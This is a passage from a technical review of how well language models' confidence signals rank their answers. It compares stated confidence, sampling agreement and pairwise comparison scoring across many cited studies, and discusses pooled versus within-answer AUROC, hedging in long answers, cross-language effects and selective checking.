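| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
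| | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, the combined score with two samples outperformed either signal alone with eight. Using fewer samples saves computation, since each one requires a reasoning model to generate another full solution.

The size of the gain is less surprising given that agreement between two samples has only two possible values: 1 if the answers match and ½ if they don't. Agreement alone splits the questions into two groups and leaves those within each group tied, and stated confidence can break the ties. In the combined score, a question with mismatched answers outranks one with matching answers only if its stated confidence is more than 50 points higher, which is rare when most scores are near the top of the scale. The combination therefore works much like sorting by agreement first and by stated confidence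 second. This probably explains why Del and colleagues found that the exact weights hardly mattered, as long as neither was close to zero.

The averages combine tasks whose results sometimes differ widely. On law questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.574 with one sample and 0.594 with eight, while agreement reached 0.614 with only two. On the competition problems, agreement had an AUROC of 0.900 with eight samples, but there were only 60 problems. Some of the improvement from adding samples may come from a different set of errors, because the majority answer from eight samples may differ from the answer in a single attempt.

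Combining signals doesn't help every model. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, a combined score raised the DeepSeek model's AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.937 to 0.926. There were so few errors that neither change is strong evidence.

### When agreement stops being informative

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a poor sign that they are correct when the model gives the same answer every time, right or wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from the GPT-4.1 family to GPQA Diamond and AIME questions, with 50 answers for each question and setting. The 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected the answers. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

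Ding reports rank correlations between agreement and correctness, which look lower than AUROCs because correctness has only two values. If a share *p* of the answers is correct and no agreement scores are tied, a rank correlation *ρ* corresponds to

AUROC ≈ ½ + *ρ* / (2√3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))).

Ties in agreement bring the true AUROC closer to 0.5, so a positive correlation gives only an upper limit. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the correlation of 0.20 means an AUROC of at most about 0.62. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate and had a correlation of 0.35, which means an AUROC of at most 0.70.

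The same pattern appeared in a small check on newer Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Opus 4.7 agreed with itself more than Sonnet 4.6 did but had a lower correlation (0.44 against 0.74), which puts the upper limits at about 0.76 and 0.94. The intervals overlap, so the result doesn't firmly rank the models, but it suggests that a stronger model's agreement with itself isn't necessarily more useful.

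The correlations were higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong attempts can scatter widely, whereas GPQA has only four options, so wrong attempts easily coincide. Some of the agreement on GPQA came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini chose the option with the same content in only 35% of cases. A user could reduce this effect by shuffling the options between samples, so that a preference for a particular letter shows up as disagreement. Shuffling wouldn't help with a shared misconception, and GPT-4.1 and the two smaller Claude models picked the same wrong option more often than expected by chance.

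It isn't clear whether stated confidence would have done better on these questions. With GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions, the correlation was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for p(true). But the intervals were wide, and stated confidence was readable for only 39 of the questions.

### Confidence before and after solving

A model can state its confidence before it attempts a question, which takes less computation if the purpose is to decide whether to attempt it. Kale tested how much it matters whether the model gives its confidence before or after answering. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 first saw only the question and were told to estimate their chance of solving it without trying to. They then tried to solve it in a separate request. In a third request, they saw the question with their own answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions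 were 750 trivia questions, 500 problems from a mathematics forum and 400 logic puzzles.

| Model | Task | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| | Mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| | Logic | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| | Mathematics | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| | Logic | 0.767 | 0.695 |

The only large change is in mathematics, where Sonnet 4.6 went from no discrimination to the best result in the table. The 95% intervals are about ±0.09, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. One explanation is that a problem's wording offers little indication of where a solution will go wrong, while the finished solution contains the faulty step.

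The limit on output length could also explain the result. Kale set it at 450 tokens, which is short for a worked mathematical solution. If the limit cut some solutions off, the model could recognise them as wrong simply because they had no ending. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it would be worth repeating with a higher limit before anyone relies on the 0.79.

In the other five rows, the change is at most 0.07 and the intervals overlap. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which used 1,800 samples per subject area, also found mostly modest improvements after answering, the largest in mathematics. Sonnet's drop in AUROC on logic puzzles is within the margin of error, but its ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472, which suggests that working through a puzzle sometimes made the model more confident in a wrong answer.

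When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, its confidence estimates rank its answers poorly even if it solves the question first. On 201 questions about local events in Maharashtra, written in Marathi by native speakers, AUROC after answering was only 0.579 for GPT-5.4 and 0.616 for Sonnet 4.6, up from 0.521 and 0.558 before answering. If a system needs an answer anyway, estimating confidence afterwards takes only one more short request, so there is little reason to use the earlier estimate.

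### Asking which answer is surer

The second way to obtain an ordering is to ask the model for choices instead of numbers. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang use the following procedure in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*.

The model first answers every question in a batch. The program then pairs each question with another one chosen at random, shows the model both questions with its answers, and prompts it with "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" It repeats this up to about 15 times for each question, with new random partners. The result is a list of pairs that records which question the model chose in each.

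To turn the list into a ranking, the program treats the questions as players in a tournament. One method is Elo, the rating system used in chess. Every question starts with 1,000 points, and the predicted chance that question *i* beats question *j* is

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ)/400))

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are their current scores. After each choice, the winner gains 400 × (1 − *P*) points and the loser loses the same number, so an unexpected win moves the scores more than an expected one. The constant of 400 is the default setting in the study.

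Suppose the model is surer of A than of B, and surer of B than of C. It never compares A with C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| A beats B | 1200 | 800 | 1000 |
| B beats C | 1200 | 1104 | 696 |

The final scores put A above C, although the model never compared them. If the program processes the same two choices in the opposite order, the scores are 1304, 896 and 800, which keeps the ranking but changes the gaps. The last step of the procedure rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which gives B 0.81 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. More comparisons and repeated passes over the list reduce this effect, but the example shows why nobody should read an Elo score as a probability of being right.

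TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of competitive games, extends this approach by giving each question a bell curve instead of a single score. The centre is the best estimate of the question's strength, and the width shrinks as the question takes part in more comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model uses a different formula,

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

and finds the scores that make the whole list of choices most likely, so the order of the choices doesn't matter. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that ranks language models by people's votes, uses Bradley-Terry instead of step-by-step Elo for that reason. In the A, B, C example the best score for A would be infinite, because A never loses. Shrivastava and colleagues add a small penalty on extreme scores to prevent this.

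### What comparison gained

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice datasets, which covered science, medicine, law, common-sense reasoning and other subjects. They tested comparison against two rating methods. In direct rating, the model gave one answer and one confidence score from 0 to 1. In repeated rating, it did this 15 times, and a formula combined the results into a single answer and score.

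Their main metric was the area under the selective-accuracy curve, which is higher when the accepted answers are more accurate. They also reported AUROC. The comparison columns below show each model's results with the best of the three scoring methods.

| Model | Area: direct | Area: repeated | Area: comparison | AUROC: direct | AUROC: repeated | AUROC: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
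| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.872 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

Comparison beat direct rating for every model on both metrics. The gain in area ranged from 1.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.1 for Llama 3.1 405B. The three scoring methods were never more than a point apart in average area, so picking the best one afterwards overstates the advantage of comparison only slightly.

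Comparison's advantage over repeated rating is weaker than the headline result suggests. Comparison had the larger area for four models and fell just short for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it had the better AUROC for only two models. The metrics probably give different results because area also depends on accuracy, and repeated rating can end up with an answer different from the model's first. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, repeated rating had the better AUROC but the smaller area, as expected if its answers were less accurate. The AUROC columns are therefore the better guide to ranking, and they show no clear winner except for Llama.

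Which method ranked answers better also depended on the subject. For Llama, comparison had the larger area on most science questions, but repeated rating did better on all three common-sense datasets.

When GPT-4o saw the two questions without its answers and had to say which was more difficult, the area fell from 0.872 to 0.819, below direct rating. The answers therefore contribute a good deal to the signal, as they did for Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics. In a second experiment, asking the model to explain its choice between answers before making it lowered the area slightly, to 0.868. The model sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers.

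### The costs of comparing

With 15 comparisons per question, a batch of 250 questions needs 3,750 calls on top of the original answers. Comparing every pair would take 31,125. Each comparison needs only a one-sentence reply, so it can take much less computation than another full solution, although a reasoning model might work at length before it chooses. Comparison still helps somewhat with fewer calls. When comparison and repeated rating used the same number of calls per question, comparison's lead in area for GPT-4o was 0.9 points with five calls and 1.8 with either ten or 15. For Llama, the lead was 2.2 points with five calls, 3.2 with ten and 4.9 with 15.

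The choices can also contradict one another. Suppose the model in the earlier example preferred A to B and B to C, but now prefers C to A. Each question has one win and one loss, so Bradley-Terry gives all three the same score. Elo gives 821 to A, 1104 to B and 1075 to C, so A drops from first to last because of the latest result. Neither result is satisfactory with only three choices, but the tie better reflects the evidence. In a large batch, other comparisons usually outweigh a few cycles like this one.

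A more basic limit is that the scores have meaning only within their batch. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) notes that only differences between scores are meaningful on the Elo scale. The rescaling gives one question a 0 even if the model answered the whole batch correctly, and gives another a 1 even if it got everything wrong. A new question has no score until the model has compared it with some of the old ones. The method is therefore suitable for sorting a batch of finished answers, but not for a chat user with a single question.

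This limit affects the measure of overconfidence in *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025). The study applied the method to six models and multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, rescaled the Elo and TrueSkill scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted accuracy from the average score to measure overconfidence. But in Elo, every point that one question gains comes from another, so the average before rescaling is always the starting value. A model with low confidence in all its answers can therefore have the same scores as one with high confidence in all of them. Subtracting accuracy from such an average will tend to make weak models look overconfident and strong models look underconfident, regardless of the confidence they would state. The study also used directly stated confidence, which doesn't have this problem, and the Elo scores can still show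 which languages a given model is more confident about.

All five models in the original experiment have been superseded, and this later study used the method without testing how well it ranks individual answers. The older results give some reason to expect smaller gains where direct rating already works. Comparison raised Llama's AUROC by 0.28 over a direct rating that was close to chance, but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by only 0.03. Claude Opus 4.6 may have little to gain, since it reached an AUROC of 0.806 on MMLU with a single rating. A model like GPT-5.6-sol, which rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100, is a better candidate because it can't give two answers the same rating when it has to choose between them.

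## Ranking claims within one answer and across topics

Most of the AUROCs so far come from large pools of separate questions, with one answer to each. Somebody reading a single long answer instead needs to find the few doubtful claims among perhaps 25. A pooled AUROC, whether high or low, doesn't show whether the model's confidence can help with this.

### When pooling makes a ranking look better

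Suppose a model makes 100 claims about famous subjects and 100 about obscure ones. It gives every easy claim a confidence of 0.9, and 90 of them are correct. It gives every hard claim 0.5, and 30 of them are correct. AUROC compares each correct claim with each incorrect one:

| Correct claim | Incorrect claim | Pairs | Higher confidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Hard | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | Correct claim | 6,300 |
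| Easy | Easy | 90 × 10 = 900 | Tie | 450 |
| Hard | Hard | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | Tie | 1,050 |
| Hard | Easy | 30 × 10 = 300 | Incorrect claim | 0 |

The credits add up to 7,800 for 9,600 pairs, an AUROC of 0.81. But the easy claims all have the same confidence score, as do the hard ones, so the AUROC within each group is 0.5. If an answer contains only hard claims, its reader can't use the scores to tell which 30% are true.

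The pooled figure is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = *w* × (AUROC over same-group pairs) + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC over mixed pairs)

where *w* is the share of pairs in which both claims come from the same group. Here *w* is 3,000/9,600, or 0.31, and it shrinks quickly as the number of groups grows. If 500 biographies have the same length and accuracy, only one pair in 500 comes from a single biography. Going from a random ranking inside every biography to a perfect one would then raise the pooled AUROC by 0.001.

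In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found nearly this situation in real data. They had five open-weight reasoning models answer each of a set of mathematics and science questions many times. One of their certainty scores was the gap in log probability between the most likely next token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the response. Its AUROC was 0.58 for pairs of responses to the same question and 0.80 for pairs from different questions. More than 99% of the pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC was also 0.80. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores they tried were close to chance within questions but still partly separated its easier questions from its harder ones. These comparisons are between whole responses, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how well confidence ranks the claims inside one response.

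### When pooling hides a good ranking

Now suppose that the model's caution differs by topic, perhaps because the developer trained it to be careful about health. The model states 0.6 for each of 100 medical claims, 90 of which are correct, and 0.8 for each of 100 trivia claims, 60 of which are correct. Correct medical claims rank below incorrect trivia claims in 90 × 40 = 3,600 pairs. Correct trivia claims rank above incorrect medical claims in 60 × 10 = 600 pairs. The other 3,300 pairs tie, and each tie counts as half. The pooled AUROC is (600 + 1,650)/7,500 = 0.30, so a reader would do better by reversing the ranking.

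Even a model that ranks claims perfectly within each topic can have this problem. If the model gave every incorrect claim in the same set 0.1 less confidence, lowering it to 0.5 for medicine and 0.7 for trivia, the AUROC would be 1 within each topic but only 0.52 when the topics are pooled.

A developer with enough marked answers can fix much of this problem by recalibrating each topic separately. In the first version of the example, replacing 0.6 with 0.9 and 0.8 with 0.6 raises the pooled AUROC from 0.30 to 0.70. The whole gain comes from knowing each topic's average accuracy, and the ranking within each topic stays at chance.

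Hedges can mislead in the same way. In Liu and Cohan's data, Qwen3-32B's "possibly" went with more agreement on science exam questions than its "probably" did on questions about obscure facts. A list that pooled both topics and ranked "probably" above "possibly" would put these two groups in the wrong order.

Readers can therefore rank claims by their hedges only when the same hedging style applies to all of them, which in practice means claims from one model, under one set of instructions, on one kind of subject. Claims within a single answer usually meet these conditions, but an answer about a drug's history and its dosage may hedge every sentence on dosage and none on history. A reader who ranks the claims by these hedges would then check the wrong half.

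### From a long answer to a list of scored claims

To measure confidence inside a long answer, a researcher has to split the answer into claims, score each claim and mark it true or false. Each step can introduce errors.

A language model usually splits the answer into claims. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, discuss the sentence "Katherine Ryan was a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer", which contains five claims. The answers in their experiments had about 25 claims each. Scoring whole sentences is simpler, but a single false detail makes a sentence false. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were right but only 46% of the sentences were. Confidence also ranked sentences less well than claims. The highest AUROC across five models and two sets of questions was 0.72 for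 sentences and 0.80 for claims.

Splitting can also lose information. "He left the team in 1994" can't be checked until "he" is replaced with the person's name. If the splitter turns "he was probably born in Leeds" into "he was born in Leeds", a study of hedging can no longer measure the hedge. Opinions must also be removed, because no source can settle them.

One way to score a claim, which appears in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), is to find the words that express it in the original answer and combine their token probabilities. The score depends partly on the kind of text. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that digits, symbols and punctuation had higher certainty on average than ordinary words, and that the later pieces of a word had higher certainty than the first. A claim that contains a date may therefore rank above one in plain words even if it is no more likely to be true. Their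 data came from mathematical and scientific reasoning, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a biography.

Sampling agreement is hard to score when a fresh answer doesn't mention the claim. Liu and Cohan's formula counts such an answer in the claim's favour. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compared two other rules on biographies by Llama 3 8B. Counting these answers against the claim gave an AUROC of 0.83, and excluding them gave 0.64. Bouchard and colleagues also got the best ranking by counting only explicit support, for all five models on both sets of questions.

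This is probably because a model that invents a detail rarely invents the same one twice. Its other answers don't contradict the detail either, since they cover other things. But a true, minor fact also looks doubtful if most fresh answers leave it out. In the 2024 study, agreement was lowest in the middle of the answers, where the models gave specifics that varied between answers.

Another approach turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times and measures how much the replies agree. This works badly for small claims. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, so replies can differ without being wrong, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. The best scores from this approach reached AUROCs of only about 0.56 to 0.65.

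Finally, someone has to mark the claims, and this is usually another language model with a Wikipedia article in front of it. The marker can misread the article, and a true claim that the article doesn't mention may count as unsupported. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, work out the effect of random marking errors. If half the claims are correct and the marker gets a share *e* of them wrong at random,

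measured AUROC ≈ ½ + (1 − 2*e*) × (true AUROC − ½).

If 10% of claims are marked wrongly at random, the measured AUROC is 0.90 for a perfect ranking and 0.66 for one with a true AUROC of 0.70. Errors that aren't random can raise or lower the measured value. In the experiments by Bouchard and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote some of the answers, split all of them into claims and marked the claims. Checking against the article should limit any tendency for the model to accept its own misconceptions, but the study's design can't rule out that tendency.

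### What studies of long answers have measured

Early work on long answers focused on the level of confidence. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with statements such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", then tested it by having it write biographies of 500 people. A second model split the biographies into claims and converted verbal hedges to probabilities, guided by a short list of human ratings. The trained model had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than versions trained for accuracy alone.

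That ECE pools the claims from all the biographies, so it doesn't show whether the less confident claims in a given biography were the false ones. In a sample paragraph about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model gave 75% to his having been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and 90% to his having won several design awards, "including the prestigious Loeb Award". The Loeb Awards are for business journalism, so the claim with the highest percentage in the paragraph is almost certainly false. One paragraph is weak evidence, but the ECE could be good even if many paragraphs had this problem.

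*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* found that calibration was worse for individual claims than for whole answers. When confidence was measured by agreement between sampled answers, the expected calibration error for Llama 3 8B's biographies was 0.100 for claims and 0.056 for answers. Each answer's score was the average over its claims, so overconfidence in some claims partly cancelled underconfidence in others.

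The 2024 study also reports AUROC for claims, as do Bouchard and colleagues:

| Study | Questions | Signal | AUROC across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Atomic Calibration* | Biographies | Sampling agreement | 0.80–0.84 |
| | Biographies | Stated confidence | 0.64–0.73 |
| | 38 varied topics | Sampling agreement | 0.74–0.82 |
| | 38 varied topics | Stated confidence | 0.63–0.77 |
| Bouchard and colleagues | Biographies | Best sampling-based score | 0.73–0.80 |
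| | Science and geography | Best sampling-based score | 0.67–0.72 |
| | Both | Stated confidence | 0.58–0.69 |

Hardly any of the pairs behind these seemingly good figures come from the same answer, because each figure covers one model's claims on a whole set of questions. Some of the success on biographies seems to come from telling famous people from obscure ones. When Bouchard and colleagues averaged the claim scores in each biography, the best scores had correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 with the share of the biography's claims that were right. The confidence scores therefore carried a good deal of information about which people the model knew well.

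On the science and geography questions, the best such correlations were only 0.37 to 0.62, and the AUROC for claims was also lower. Bouchard and colleagues chose the subjects of those questions from the longest Wikipedia articles in each category, so the models' knowledge probably varied less from subject to subject. If so, an AUROC of about 0.7 may be closer to what a reader can expect within one answer. *IUQ* (2026) reports a similar gap, with one claim score averaging 0.835 on biographies and 0.731 on more varied questions. The question sets also differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

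Amit and colleagues measured the ranking inside single answers, which few studies have done. They gave more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, tasks with exactly one correct long answer, such as multiplying two matrices, predicting a program's output or writing the complement of a DNA sequence. This let a program mark every item without a language model to split or check the answer. When they compared only items from the same answer, many of the models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7. They based most of the confidence scores on token probabilities, which ranked items better than stated confidence did.

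This is the most direct evidence available, and it is discouraging, but it may understate what models can do. An item counted as correct only in its exact position, so if a model skipped one word in a list, nearly every later word counted as an error, even if the model was right to be sure of the word itself. Amit and colleagues also tried a more lenient matching rule, which raised measured accuracy, but they kept the strict rule for their main results. Matrix cells and DNA letters also differ from facts about a person, and a model may be better at judging which facts it knows than which multiplication it got wrong.

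The errors also tended to come in runs. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. Some of this reflects harder questions, so Amit and colleagues took the DNA answers, replaced some correct letters with wrong ones and had the models continue. The later letters became less accurate. In tasks like these, at least, one confirmed error is a reason to distrust what follows it, regardless of the model's confidence.

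Researchers could easily report the missing figure for ordinary prose. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) samples repeated solutions to each problem, computes AUROC separately for each problem that has both right and wrong solutions, and averages over the problems. The same calculation would work for long answers, with true and false claims in place of right and wrong solutions. An answer with nine true claims and one false one supplies only nine true-false pairs, so the average would need many answers to be stable.

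It would also leave out every answer that is entirely true. A within-answer AUROC therefore measures how well confidence locates an error in an answer that contains one. The pooled signal is useful for deciding whether to check an answer at all, because that decision requires comparing answers.

### Hedging words inside long answers

There is less evidence on hedging words in long answers, and most of it is older. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, asked ten models to write paragraphs covering a fixed list of facts, such as a film's director, cast, running time and awards, and to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. To find out what each model knew, they also asked it about each fact separately five times, and counted the fact as unknown if all five answers were wrong.

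The models hedged very few of the facts they didn't know, from 0.8% for Llama 3 70B to 6.0% for GPT-4. For nine of the ten, most of the hedges fell on facts they did know. Yang and colleagues write that AUROC doesn't apply to a yes-or-no signal such as the presence of a hedge, but with half credit for ties it does:

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of unknown facts hedged − share of known facts hedged).

The published percentages imply that GPT-4 knew about 85% of the facts, and that it hedged on 6.8% of the facts it knew and 6.0% of the facts it didn't. Its AUROC for separating known from unknown facts is therefore 0.50, the same as chance. The same calculation gives between 0.49 and 0.51 for all ten models. Most of them hedged so rarely that their hedges could hardly have ranked anything. GPT-4 hedged more often, but not mainly on the facts it didn't know.

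All ten models are from 2024 or earlier. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer open-weight models, but on short answers and without asking for hedges. Human raters found hedges in 24.7% of the wrong answers and 11.1% of the right ones. The AUROC was 0.56, so hedges did little to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, even across different questions. Half the prompts were missing information needed to answer the question. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the models answered these incomplete questions anyway, their error rate was 52%, compared with 39% for complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that chance could explain.

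The 0.56 figure is pooled across models. Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers and Nemotron 3 Super only 17.5%, so the figure for one model could be somewhat higher or lower. Still, 0.56 is well below the 0.70 to 0.78 that Tao and colleagues got with a prompt that asked for hedges and a judge that read the whole explanation. Sadi and colleagues' test is probably closer to what a reader of ordinary chatbot text faces.

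Neither study compares hedged with unhedged claims within one answer. Published figures do not establish whether a current model's hedges fall on the weakest claims in a long answer.

### Comparing across languages

A company that serves several countries may want to rank answers in different languages in one list. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much language affects confidence, measured by P(True), in ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It used three sets of questions in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi.

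Yeom and colleagues separately varied the language of the question, the language requested for the answer, and the language of the confidence question (whether the answer is true). To isolate the effect on confidence, they held each answer fixed and changed only the language of the confidence question. On average, this shifted ECE by up to 0.04 and AUROC by at most 0.02. The ordering within one language setting therefore depends little on the language of the confidence question. Requesting the answer in the same language as either the question or the confidence question raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 on two of the three sets but did not improve calibration.

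Confidence in some answers changed much more than these averages suggest. One correct French answer had a confidence of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. In a list that mixed English and Hindi instructions, an answer like this could rank at the top or the bottom depending only on the language of its instruction. An overseer can avoid this by always asking for confidence in the same language, whatever language the answers are in.

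It wouldn't remove differences that come from the language of the questions and answers. Yeom and colleagues computed AUROC separately for each combination of languages and never pooled them, so their results don't show whether a Hindi answer with a confidence of 0.8 is as likely to be right as an English answer with the same confidence.

Testing this would also require a grader that is equally reliable in every language. Yeom and colleagues found that accuracy on translated multiple-choice questions was 19.8 percentage points higher in English than in Hindi when they checked the chosen option against the answer key. When a language model graded the answers, the gap was only 3.8 points, because this grader accepted many wrong options. Some of the 19.8-point gap comes from faulty translations, which reviewers found in up to 10 of the 24 Hindi questions they checked.

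## Using the ordering to decide what to accept, check or withhold

A reader with time to check five of the ten claims in the earlier worked example should choose the five with the lowest confidence scores. These are the same five claims for models A and B, and they contain three of the four errors, while five claims picked at random would contain two on average. The rule "check anything below 0.9" does far worse because it depends on the level of the scores. It selects no claims from model A, whose lowest score is exactly 0.90, and all ten from model B.

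Ranking claims by confidence is enough to decide what to check when the amount of checking is fixed in advance and every error would do about the same harm. When some errors would do more harm than others, the reader has to multiply each claim's chance of being wrong by the harm the error would do, and a ranking doesn't provide those chances. Suppose an answer about a bridge gives a death toll with a 40% chance of being wrong and a load limit with a 5% chance. If a wrong load limit would do 100 times as much harm, the reader should check the load limit first, even though the model is much more confident in it.

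| Decision | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Check the 20 least certain of 100 claims | Order |
| Send the least certain tenth of the questions to a larger model | Order |
| Check claims whose errors differ in cost | A probability for each claim |
| Act on one claim or leave it | A probability for that claim |
| Keep errors below 5% among accepted answers | Order, plus cases with known outcomes |
| Follow the model or one's own judgment | The model's accuracy at that confidence, and one's own |

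### How many errors the ordering finds

Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, tested 20 models on 524 questions about learning, attention, planning and other cognitive skills. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it, which gives four levels of confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of the questions overall and on 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.4 were 92.4% and 96.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept almost every answer and was right equally often on those it kept and those it withdrew, so accepting only its most confident answers did not improve accuracy.

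The gains look small because accuracy was already high. Sonnet's accuracy on its most confident 80% of answers was 96.6%, so the remaining fifth contained about 63% of its errors. But with only four levels of confidence, a cutoff at 80% often falls inside a group of tied answers, and which ones are accepted then depends on how the analysis sorts them. Qwen 80B Think withdrew five answers and had an AUROC of 0.518, yet its accuracy rose by 2.4 points at 80% coverage. Confidence that close to chance can hardly explain the rise, so the sorting of ties may have inflated other models' gains too.

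DeepSeek-R1's confidence ordering was reversed. It was right on 85.3% of all the questions but on only 11.3% of the tenth it was most confident about. It kept 95 answers, of which a quarter were right, and withdrew 429, of which 98.6% were right. A system that showed users only the kept answers would show them mostly errors. But an overseer could detect the reversal from a few dozen marked answers and check the kept answers instead of the withdrawn ones, which would find 71 of the model's 77 errors. Cacioli reports R1's AUROC for only two of the six kinds of task, 0.504 for one and 0.000 for the other, so the reversal may come mostly from one kind.

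The same improvement can look large or small depending on how a study reports it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) asked models to verify their own answers and compared this signal with the average log probability of the answer's tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, it reports that self-verification raised the share of answers that could be accepted at a 10% error rate from 0.9% to 46.3%. At 80% coverage, meaning that 80% of answers were accepted, the error rate fell more modestly, from 36.9% to 27.1%. The share accepted can jump because a small change in the curve of error rate against coverage may bring a long stretch of it below 10%. On questions designed to trigger misconceptions, self-verification gave an error rate of 39.5% at 80% coverage, and adding up the answer's log probabilities did better, at 37.5%.

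A second model can also supply the ordering. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) ranked answers by how much a second model disagreed with them, and the 20% of MMLU answers with the least disagreement were almost all correct. The ranking requires no graded answers. The paper also proposes using disagreement to trigger abstention, but choosing the threshold requires either graded answers or a fixed budget of abstentions.

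The most detailed evidence on checking comes from typed decision models, which don't write text. They receive a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) audited two of them: Jev, available only through its vendor's interface, and Laya, which has open weights. The main task was to identify what somebody wants from a voice assistant, with five options per request.

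On 1,000 Portuguese requests, Jev made 53 errors. The 100 or so answers to which it gave the lowest probabilities contained 32 of them, compared with about five in a random 100. Reviewers would have found about one error for every three of these low-probability answers they checked, and about one for every six in the next 100. After that, almost no errors remained. Jev also gave 728 answers a probability of 1.00, and four of those were wrong. Since all 728 tie, reviewers couldn't use the ordering to find those four.

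### When a decision needs a probability

Suppose that acting on a correct claim gains 1 and acting on a wrong one costs 4, while leaving the claim alone costs nothing. If the claim has probability *p* of being right, acting on it is worth

*p* − 4(1 − *p*)

on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. More generally, with a gain *G* and a loss *L*, the cutoff is *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Applying this cutoff directly to the ten claims gives poor results for both models. All of model A's scores are above 0.8, so the reader accepts every claim and gets 6 − 16 = −10. None of model B's scores are above 0.8, so the reader accepts nothing and gets 0. Both models rank the claims in the same order, and using that order to accept only the top three would have given the reader 3.

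*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same trade-off to score models. With a required probability *τ*, a correct answer earns 1 − *τ*, a wrong one loses *τ*, and an abstention scores 0. The average score is then

utility = coverage × (1 − risk − *τ*)

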